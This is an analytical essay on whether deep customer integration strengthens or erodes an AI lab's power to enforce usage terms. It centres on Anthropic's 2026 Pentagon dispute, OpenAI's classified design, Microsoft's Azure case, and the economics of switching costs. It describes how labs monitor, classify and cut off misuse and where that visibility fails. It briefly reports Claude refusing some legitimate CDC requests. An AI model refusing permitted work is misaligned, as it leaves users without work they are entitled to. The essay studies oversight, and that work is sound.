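# Whether Deep Integration Strengthens or Erodes an AI Lab's Power to Enforce Safety Terms

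## Safety terms, integration and bargaining power

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, sell access to those models under rules about how customers may use them. The rules meant to prevent serious harm are the lab's safety terms, whether they appear in a published usage policy or a negotiated contract. They may forbid using a model for mass surveillance, for example, or for weapons that choose and fire on targets with no human involved. A customer that is only trying the model out can easily accept these terms or walk away. The harder case is a customer that, after a year or two, has built software, procedures and staff routines around the model and now wants to do something the terms forbid. The question is whether the lab has more or less power to enforce its terms by then.

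Deep integration could plausibly strengthen or weaken a lab's power to enforce safety terms. A customer that would have to rebuild half its systems to remove a model may accept limits it dislikes. But the lab may also get used to the revenue and bend its rules to keep it, which is known as customer capture. Or the customer may become alarmed at how much it depends on one supplier's goodwill and turn against the supplier.

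A 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) supported both views. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* quoted a senior official as saying that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" from military systems, which is a reason to expect a lab to get its way. But the official also said the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", and that threat is a reason to doubt that a lab would prevail.

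### What safety terms forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who use Claude through a cloud provider or another company's product. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the document. The policy bans developing software for weapons, including targeting and fire control. It also bans tracking people's movements, communications or associations without their consent. Other prohibited uses include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management.

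Read literally, that would rule out much of what armed forces do, so the policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, provided Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The Pentagon used Claude under such terms. The fullest public account of them is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of two lawsuits Anthropic brought over the dispute. As of January 2026, the military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the dispute was over those two bans.

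OpenAI, a rival lab, published a similar list when it agreed at the end of February to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

### The "all lawful uses" clause

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. This clause, also worded "all lawful uses" or "all lawful purposes", lets the government use a model for anything the law allows and bars the vendor from adding further limits. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was pressing four labs to accept this standard, including for weapons development, intelligence collection and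 battlefield operations.

The clause leaves legal limits in place but removes the vendor's own restrictions on legal conduct, and the argument is about how much conduct those restrictions cover. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Axios noted that the Pentagon can already collect social media posts and concealed-carry permits. A model could combine such records on a scale that no office of human analysts could manage, without anyone breaking a law.

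A fully autonomous weapon can also be lawful. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then picks its own targets. It adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in a fully autonomous weapon. The dispute was over who would decide about such uses in future.

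Pentagon officials told Axios that Anthropic's two bans left too many gray areas to be workable. They have a point, since no law or contract term in the dispute defines when surveillance becomes "mass". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a court brief on the government's side, objected more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful military uses. In a post reproduced by the government technology news site MeriTalk, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the armed forces must have "full access" to a company's models once its technology sits inside sensitive military systems. By this reasoning, a customer becomes less able to tolerate a vendor's limits as integration deepens. This is a reason to expect integration to erode the vendor's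 power to enforce safety terms, even when the customer has no wish to punish anybody.

OpenAI's contract combines the "all lawful purposes" clause with some limits. Its weapons restriction applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, which makes it a narrow ban given what Directive 3000.09 permits. OpenAI relies more on running the models only in the cloud, since a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The contract's surveillance wording is stronger. On 2 March the company announced added language against deliberate monitoring of US persons, including through personal data bought on the open market. This addition fills part of the gap that worried Anthropic.

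### The layers of integration

Integration is the degree to which a customer's software, procedures, security approvals and staff habits depend on one model. The table divides it into five layers because each has its own switching cost, meaning the one-off expense, time, retraining and risk of moving to another supplier. The facts about Claude come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, except for the uses in the last row, which come from Anthropic's own description as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The right-hand column is inferred from the nature of each layer.

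| Layer | In the Pentagon's use of Claude | What a customer must do to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions of Claude for national security customers | Rewrite instructions and retest results on a new model |
| Cloud platform | Partner companies' platforms, through which the Pentagon reaches Claude Gov | Get a rival model onto the same platform, or connect a new platform |
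| Integrator's software | Defense contractors' products that contain Claude, or that contractors built with its help | Wait for each contractor to rebuild and retest its product |
| Security approval | A Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting; certification for sensitive unclassified data | Put the new supplier and its product through review, unless they have already passed |
| Staff habit | Intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations | Retrain people, who must also learn where the new model goes wrong |

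An integrator is a company, such as Palantir, that builds another firm's model into a system it sells to the end user. If the integrator can swap one model for another without changing the interface, deep integration may tie the end user closely to the integrator and hardly at all to the lab. The integrator can also be the party that agrees to the lab's safety terms, as when the Pentagon's platform partners agreed to Anthropic's military usage policy.

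A signed contract does not amount to integration either. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Seven months later, Axios reported that Claude was still the only model available on the military's classified systems. Only Anthropic, then, had completed the steps in the lower rows of the table for classified work. Choice explains part of the difference. OpenAI says it held back from classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

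### Lock-in, irreplaceability and the outside option

A customer is locked in when switching costs keep it with a supplier it would not choose if it were starting over. A supplier is irreplaceable when no rival can do the job soon enough, whatever the switching cost. The two are easy to confuse because the customer stays in both cases.

A customer may stay with a supplier because switching is difficult, which is lock-in, or because there is no other supplier, which makes the supplier irreplaceable. A household that has banked in one place for twenty years is locked in. A dozen other banks would do just as well, but moving its salary and thirty bills would mean a month of forms and a missed payment or two. The same household's water company is irreplaceable because it supplies the only main in the street. The household has spent nothing on learning to use that company's water and would switch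 tomorrow if it could. It can change banks by spending time and money, but it can't change water companies unless a second pipe is laid.

Military buyers have their own terms for the second problem. A sole source is a purchase with only one qualified supplier, and a second source is another supplier the buyer qualifies to avoid depending on the first.

Each side's bargaining power depends on its outside option, meaning what it would have if the deal ended. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so the direct loss from ending it would be less than 1% of the company's $14 billion annual revenue each year. But a government can also do damage beyond its own contract. A supply-chain-risk designation, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its systems and from contractors' work on them, threatened far more of Anthropic's business.

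The Pentagon's outside option is harder to judge. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". A senior administration official told Axios that competing models "are just behind" in specialized government applications, which would complicate an abrupt switch. The official's account deserves more weight because it conceded a weakness, whereas Hegseth was bargaining and had an incentive to make the alternatives sound good. If the official was right, the Pentagon was locked in to Claude, but only until rival models caught up and gained approval.

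Each side feared hold-up, which is the use of the other side's sunk investment in a relationship to extract better terms. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported the Pentagon's argument that it could not rely on Anthropic because the company might cut off service at any time over its "ideological" views. Anthropic's conduct up to that point does not fit the definition well. Its two bans had been in the military terms from the start, it was asking for nothing new, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another vendor. But the Pentagon was worried about what a supplier could do later, in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic's past conduct only partly answers that worry. Anthropic had sunk investments as well, including the dedicated models and a year and a half of vetting, and the Pentagon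 wanted to change the terms after Anthropic had made those investments.

### Three meanings of enforcement

"Enforcing" safety terms can mean any of three things. A lab may detect that a customer has used the model in a forbidden way. It may stop that use by blocking the model's output or cutting off access. Or it may keep a term in the next contract when the customer asks to remove it.

Anthropic has the means to detect and stop misuse by ordinary customers. A safeguards team monitors use, some automatic filters block outputs as they are generated, and Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, suspend or end its access. The company had almost none of these controls at the Pentagon. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among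 the undisputed facts that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. OpenAI says it will be able to verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines because, under its own arrangement, it runs the filters and has cleared staff on hand.

Anthropic still had the power to keep its terms in the next contract, but its record there is mixed. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon proposed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department-wide platform, and demanded an end to all usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Whether that counts as successful enforcement depends on what the terms are for. Anthropic avoided authorizing two uses it thought unsafe, but without a contract, its terms don't limit what the Pentagon does with another company's model.

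### Chronology of the dispute

The dates come mainly from the California court's order, the Congressional Research Service and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The latest position is from Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

- **2024:** US defense and intelligence agencies begin using Claude.
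- **March 2025:** The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov.
- **July 2025:** Anthropic wins a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.
- **Autumn 2025:** The Pentagon demands an "all lawful uses" clause.
- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept.
- **27 February:** President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directs the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk.
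- **9 March:** Anthropic sues in California and in the D.C. Circuit appeals court.
- **26 March:** The California court issues a preliminary injunction.
- **8 April:** The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend a parallel designation under a separate statute.
- **27 August:** The California court rules for Anthropic on most claims.
- **25 September:** A D.C. Circuit panel upholds the parallel designation, 2–1.
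- **13 October:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- **20 November:** The request is still pending.

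## What a lab can see and stop once its model is embedded

Most of a lab's tools for detecting and stopping forbidden uses work best while the model runs on computers the lab controls. Customers that build a great deal around a model often want to run it in their own cloud account, inside a contractor's software, or on a classified network with no internet connection. Each of these moves deprives the lab of some of its tools.

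### The tools of enforcement

Training a model to refuse certain requests is the only tool that travels with the model's files and works without anyone at the lab watching. But the model has little besides the conversation to go on, and a stalker and a detective may ask for the same help in the same words. Refusals can also block legitimate customers. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make Claude usable for the agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

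Live classifiers are separate programs that score prompts and answers as they pass, and some can block them. A classifier has to sit between the user and the model and be able to interrupt the exchange. Someone also has to keep it updated, because users look for ways around it.

Reviewing accounts and logs is slower. Staff or software search stored conversations for patterns that a single prompt wouldn't reveal. This requires stored records, permission to read them and some knowledge of who the customer is.

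A lab can enforce contract terms only against a party that has agreed to them, and only if it has evidence of a breach and a penalty it is willing to impose. To withdraw service, it must either control the computers that run the model or have a partner that will cut the customer off.

The table compares the five tools across four settings. The reseller column describes Claude on Amazon's cloud, and the last column describes Claude Gov. The integrator column is partly inference, because the details depend on the integrator's contract and on where it runs the model.

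| Tool | Lab's own service | Cloud reseller | Integrator's product | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work | Work | Work, but the model may see only a fragment of the task | Work, but the lab can't change them after delivery |
| Live classifiers | Lab runs them and can block | Run inside the reseller's systems | Depend on where the model runs | Record scores the lab can't see; can't block |
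| Review of accounts and logs | Lab can read what it stores | Reseller reviews the strongest models' traffic | Lab sees the integrator's account at most | Lab sees nothing |
| Contract terms | Bind the user directly | Bind the user, with the reseller in between | Bind the integrator first | Bind on paper only |
| Withdrawal of service | Lab suspends the account | Reseller suspends the account | Lab can cut off the integrator, and all its users with it | Lab can only withhold the next model |

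### The lab's own service

Anthropic's record on its own service shows how much a lab can find out when it has all five tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an account linked to Iran was using Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces. According to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), Anthropic could tell that the user had built a program with Claude's help to track naval positions from public data, and had gathered the names of US personnel from captions on military photographs. Anthropic banned the account, built new detections and passed what it knew to the authorities, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

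In June, Anthropic banned another account that was building a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Anthropic caught this account before the platform was operating.

But even on its own service, a lab sees only text and has to guess at the consequences. Anthropic could not establish whether Iran had used the handbooks in any military operation. Detection can also come late. According to Axios, the Chinese government used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's social media posts were and then pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning. Nobody can tell from a list of the cases Anthropic caught how many it missed.

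### A cloud reseller

Many businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several labs. Under the traditional arrangement, the labs had no view of customers because AWS ran the models in accounts the labs could not enter and did not store prompts or pass them on, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains.

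In June 2026 Anthropic tried to regain some of that visibility. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that prompts and answers for its most capable models would be kept for 30 days on every platform to support safety work. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to let AWS send their data to Anthropic, where staff might read it. Security analysts at Securosis objected strongly that regulated companies had chosen Bedrock so that no model provider would see their data. Without that guarantee, they wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

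Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement within three months. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that enterprises had complained they could hardly use the best models with sensitive information. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps Fable prompts and answers for up to 30 days instead and may review them, and Anthropic receives none of them. AWS may also suspend customers who break the terms, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic still has some influence because it makes human review a condition of access to these models. But it has to trust AWS to review the data properly, and AWS earns money from the customers it reviews.

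Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible companies can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while software checks for misuse. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported that the customer's own staff will do any human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that the same controls will be available to companies that buy directly from Anthropic, so the program also limits what Anthropic can read on its own service.

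This arrangement is sensible for a bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank and Anthropic want to catch the same person. It offers much less protection when the customer's leadership has decided on the forbidden use, as in a dispute like the Pentagon's, because the reviewer then works for the people breaking the terms.

### An integrator's product

The best-known military product containing Claude is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. US Central Command uses it to generate targets, rank them by strategic importance and help match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Maven combines Claude with other AI tools.

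An integrator's software can hide a forbidden use even from a lab that has access to the prompts. The software writes many of the prompts itself, and it may split a job into pieces that look harmless separately. From a request to rank forty sites by importance, the lab can't tell who will act on the list. If the lab withdraws its model from the integrator, it also cuts off every agency that uses the product, not just the one breaking the terms.

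A lab in this position can still ask questions, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the customer may hold them against it. In a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, had moral or legal concerns, or meant something else. Anthropic took no known step to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, still cited the questioning as part of Anthropic's "hostile posture", which other labs that supply the military through contractors will have noticed.

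### Claude Gov on classified networks

Anthropic has the least ability to see and stop how its models are used with Claude Gov. When it announced the Claude Gov models in 2025, Anthropic said it had built them exclusively for national security customers, based on their feedback. Judge Rita Lin described the safeguards that remain on the models in her August 2026 order deciding Anthropic's California case.

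Anthropic cannot see the prompts sent to Claude Gov or the risk scores that the model's one remaining monitor records. The monitor cannot block anything, so the usage limits are purely contractual.

Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, it can no longer access the model, alter it or shut it down. The model is also static, so Anthropic can't send it a small update, as a software company would, and has to train a new model to replace it. Before any replacement goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud providers compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

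Much of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a reason to play down its control, because the Pentagon had justified the supply-chain-risk designation partly by the fear of backdoors. But the government had an even stronger reason to prove that Anthropic had access, and it offered no evidence of any. Lin treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

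A model keeps its trained refusals after it is embedded, but they can do little to enforce the lab's terms. The Pentagon tests each model before approving it and can reject one that refuses too often. Those tests might miss some refusals. At a hearing in July, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported. But Anthropic doesn't seem to count on missed refusals, since it gave evidence that it had no technological means of enforcing the two bans.

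The contract terms depended on the customer in the same way. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Michael took this as a demand for a role in operational decisions, and an officer in the middle of a battle would understandably not want to make that call. But if the officer didn't call, Anthropic would not find out.

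A missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of US operations in the country. Amnesty International reported that at least 120 children were among the dead. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The company had no access, he said, and "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (quoted in The Next Web). He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision".

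The Next Web rightly found these two statements difficult to reconcile. Amodei could know that the rules required a human decision, and perhaps that Maven's design included one, but he couldn't tell from either whether anyone gave the decision real thought. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have worked in parallel, so the pace doesn't prove that they rushed. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting speeds up. Anthropic can't check whether that happened, though the Pentagon might be able to from its own records.

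Anthropic could list the photo captions that an Iran-linked user had searched for American sailors' names, but it could not tell whether its model had helped select targets for an American strike. The Iran-linked user had an account on Anthropic's service. Anthropic knew far less about what the American military was doing, although the military was a far more important customer.

### OpenAI's design for classified use

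OpenAI says a lab can do classified work without losing this much visibility. When it announced its Pentagon agreement, it argued that other labs had reduced their guardrails and "relied primarily on usage policies" in national security work. Lin's findings about Claude Gov largely support that criticism.

OpenAI described an arrangement meant to keep most of its enforcement tools. The company said it runs its own filters in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety layer and can update the classifiers. Its engineers with security clearances work alongside government users, and it will not supply models without safety training. OpenAI may terminate the contract if the government violates it. As described, the arrangement restores live classifiers and some human review, and makes withdrawal practical.

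Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. The label counts for little without an argument behind it, because Anthropic is a rival that had just lost the customer. A more practical doubt was whether the system existed yet. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported, citing The New York Times, that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. OpenAI's page dates from around the signing, so it is evidence of what the company planned but not of how well the plan works.

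Other problems would remain even with better engineering. A classifier can enforce only what the contract forbids, and OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes within its stated limits. If an analyst asks the model to summarize the movements of 500 people, whether that is forbidden surveillance may depend on who the people are, where the data came from and which legal authority covers it. The prompt may include none of this. Cleared staff could ask, but classification rules may stop them from sharing the answer with the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

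OpenAI's argument that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device also has a gap. It holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon that stays connected could receive its targets from a model that OpenAI keeps in the cloud. OpenAI would then have to rely on its classifiers and staff to notice this use.

Even so, OpenAI's design is better than seeing nothing. If a user typed an openly forbidden request, OpenAI would have a chance to block it, while Anthropic would not have known about it.

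### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

The clearest case of a supplier enforcing its terms against a military customer comes from cloud computing. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

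Microsoft had learned of the breach from The Guardian. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the newspaper's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". During its review, Microsoft examined its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, but never opened the Israeli Ministry of Defense's files. An outside law firm, Covington & Burling, worked under the same restriction, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

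Those records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that it was using AI services. This supported parts of the newspaper's account, and Microsoft judged it enough to act on. But a storage bill does not show what the data contains. In May, before the Guardian article, Microsoft (2025) had said that it also could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies.

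Microsoft's ignorance was partly chosen, because it ran the servers but had promised customers not to open their files in such an investigation. With Claude Gov, by contrast, Anthropic could not look even if it changed its policy. Microsoft could still turn services off because it ran the servers.

Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article appeared, and by then the customer had probably moved the data. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, quoting The Guardian, names the customer as Unit 8200 and says the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions. If this is right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but may not have disrupted the surveillance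 much.

The reforms Microsoft announced afterwards are consistent with a company that doesn't expect to see more of its customers' content in future. Microsoft is strengthening its checks on national security customers before they sign, and has given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the US. It announced no plan to inspect customers' content.

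### Visibility and the customer's fear of control

A lab could respond by demanding more access, but the customers that depend on it most have the most reason to refuse. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic answered in an April court filing that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. This was a good answer to the fear of sabotage, but it was also an admission that Anthropic relied on the Pentagon to keep its word on the two bans.

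OpenAI's design lets the company run and update filters on a live military system, so it could, in principle, also interfere with that system. The Pentagon worried about Anthropic's control and has grounds to worry about OpenAI's too, especially as more operations depend on the model.

A lab may still find it easy to monitor a deeply dependent customer, such as a software company that builds its whole product on the lab's own service. But customers with secret or dangerous work tend to want the model on systems that no outsider can monitor or switch off, and their uses are often the ones that safety terms are meant to limit. Once the model runs on such a system, the lab's remaining leverage is its ability to withhold the next model, and that leverage is only as strong as the customer's difficulty in switching to another supplier.

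## How switching costs become bargaining power over terms

Economists have studied the power that switching costs give sellers for decades, but they have mostly studied power over prices. Their results need some adjusting before they apply to safety terms.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

A buyer with high switching costs may stay with one seller for years, but often on short contracts that leave later prices open, as Klemperer explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005).

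Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, work out the simplest case, with two identical sellers, one buyer and two years. Suppose either seller spends 50 a year to supply the service, and the buyer would have to spend 30 to change sellers in the second year. The rival can't charge less than 50 that year without losing money, so switching would cost the buyer at least 80, and the current seller can charge just under 80. Both sellers expect whoever wins the buyer in the first year to make 30 in the second, so they undercut each other until the first-year price is 20. In general, the price is c − s in the first year and c + s in the second, where c is the yearly cost of supply and s is the switching cost.

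The buyer pays 100 over the two years, which is exactly what the service costs to supply. Lock-in doesn't harm the buyer, because the early discount offsets the later markup. The buyer doesn't need to think ahead, since competition between the sellers sets the discount.

In practice, buyers usually do worse, since sellers may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts. Klemperer reports that switching costs raise profits in most theoretical models. Cabral (2012) found that most empirical studies link switching costs to higher prices, though some find lower prices. In a related paper, Cabral showed that low switching costs can make a market more competitive if sellers care enough about future profits.

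A seller that charges everyone the same price has to choose between a low price that attracts new customers and a high price that earns more from locked-in ones. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, treats this choice as central to how switching costs affect competition. If the same holds for usage rules, a lab that is still competing for market share has a reason to be lenient even with locked-in customers on whom it could already impose stricter rules.

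Government buyers get locked in too. Farrell and Klemperer describe Greenstein's 1993 study of US federal agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s. An agency was likely to buy from its existing vendor, even after Greenstein controlled for other reasons the two might suit each other. But the study did not measure whether the vendor could also impose conditions that the agency disliked.

Sellers can exploit a locked-in customer by lowering quality as well as by raising prices, and future quality is harder to specify in a contract than future prices. A new usage restriction lowers quality for the customer, because the same money now buys a model that does less. A company that relies on a lab's published policy instead of negotiated terms has little protection against this. The Pentagon had less cause for surprise, because its terms had included the two bans from the start. When it first read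 them, it could have asked for a concession in return or declined to build on Claude.

### Hold-up and unfinished contracts

*Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Oliver Williamson's Nobel prize lecture in economics, starts from investments that lose value outside one relationship. Many sellers may compete for a buyer before anyone makes these investments, but afterwards the buyer and its chosen seller depend on each other, both during the contract and at renewal.

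Oliver Hart, another Nobel laureate, illustrated this for UBS with the example of a coal mine. At first, any of the country's power companies could build a plant next to the mine. Once one of them has, the two are largely stuck with each other.

Organizations make some of these investments without anyone deciding to. Staff learn by using a product, and Williamson counts what they learn as an investment in the relationship. An organization can therefore become dependent on a supplier before its leaders notice.

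Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, described on the All-In podcast how the Pentagon came to worry about depending on Anthropic, as Ma reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026). After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic has called the question routine. Michael said it made him wonder what would happen if the software failed, or refused a request, during the next such raid. He told Hegseth, and the leadership saw that it was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". The Pentagon had first demanded the "all lawful uses" clause the previous autumn, so this episode can't explain how the dispute began, but it may explain why a disagreement over contract wording became urgent.

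A contract that covered every possible event would remove the danger, but Williamson argues that nobody can write one for a complicated deal, because people can't foresee enough. Michael made the same point to Pirate Wires about the hypothetical cases he and Anthropic had argued over: "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". Williamson thinks most people keep their promises most of the time, but he expects gaps in a contract to cause trouble when something unusual happens and the stakes are high. Armies plan for such situations, so the Pentagon had more reason than most customers to worry about gaps.

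A wary buyer can demand a binding commitment before it invests. If it doesn't get one, it may do the work itself or drop the project. It can also invest in something less specialized that performs somewhat worse. For a customer of an AI lab, that means building software that works with any model but suits each one a little less well.

Anthropic had in effect already given the Pentagon one such commitment. It has no access to deployed copies of Claude Gov, so it can't extract concessions by threatening to cut them off during an operation.

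A buyer can also accept later hold-up and ask for compensation in advance. Farrell and Klemperer note that this can be efficient, and it may suit a company that buys office software. It suits an army badly, because an earlier discount doesn't help a unit whose software has just stopped working.

Buyers who foresee switching costs settle the terms early, while several sellers still want their business. Hegseth's January order did this for the Pentagon's future AI contracts by requiring the clause in every one. The Pentagon was late to do this for its existing classified work, which already ran on Claude under the two bans. But it first made its demand while discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, where it had built nothing around Claude and could easily walk away. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in those talks, which suggests that the prospect of new business gave the Pentagon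 some leverage over the existing work.

### Fallbacks and deadlines

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed what became the standard way to predict how two sides will divide the gains from a deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks:

(customer's gain) × (lab's gain)

If the two sides can pay each other in money, and value it equally, they split the total gain in half. Suppose a customer would gain 60 over three years by staying with its lab, and 30 of that is the switching cost it avoids. The lab would make a profit of 60 from the customer, so the split is already equal. If switching becomes free, the customer's gain from staying falls to 30, and the total falls from 120 to 90. An equal split then gives each side 45, so the lab has to cut its price by 15. The switching cost of 30 was therefore worth 15 to the lab, even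 though the customer never paid it.

The result depends on choosing the right fallback. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied bargainers who take turns making offers. In one version, they settle because they prefer to agree sooner, and in the other because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes very small, both versions approach Nash's solution, but with different fallbacks. In the first, the fallback is how each side fares while the talks continue, and in the second, it is how each would fare after a breakdown.

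During the winter, neither side in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic lost much by waiting, because the military kept using Claude and Anthropic kept its customer. That changed when Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic risked losing far more than one contract if the talks broke down. Hegseth then ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which reduced the harm of a breakdown to the Pentagon but not to Anthropic.

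When delay pushes the two sides to settle, a rival's offer changes the deal only if the customer would do better by taking it. The quality of the Pentagon's alternatives therefore matters. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he told Anthropic about the many other vendors. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon is unlikely to have kept negotiating if it had found an equally good model on better terms.

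### A model of the customer's choice

A small model can separate the power a lab gets from switching costs from the power it gets by having no close rival. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it ignores interest rates and uncertainty. It has five quantities:

- **V** is what the customer gains each year from the lab's model, after paying for it and before counting any restriction.
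- **W** is what the customer would gain each year from the best rival, which has no such restriction.
- **S** is the one-off cost of switching.
- **R** is what the restriction costs the customer each year.
- **T** is the number of years the customer looks ahead.

A customer that stays and accepts the restriction gets T × (V − R). A customer that leaves gets T × W − S. Staying is at least as good when:

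R ≤ (V − W) + S/T

The right-hand side is the largest yearly loss the customer will accept. The first part, V − W, is the lab's yearly advantage over its best rival. The second part is the switching cost spread over future years, so it shrinks as the customer looks further ahead.

If V = 100, W = 90, S = 30 and R = 25, a customer that looks one year ahead will tolerate a loss of up to 10 + 30 = 40, so it accepts the restriction. A customer that looks three years ahead spreads the switching cost over those years and will tolerate only 10 + 10 = 20 a year, which is less than R, so it leaves. The table also shows the case where the rival is much worse, with W = 60.

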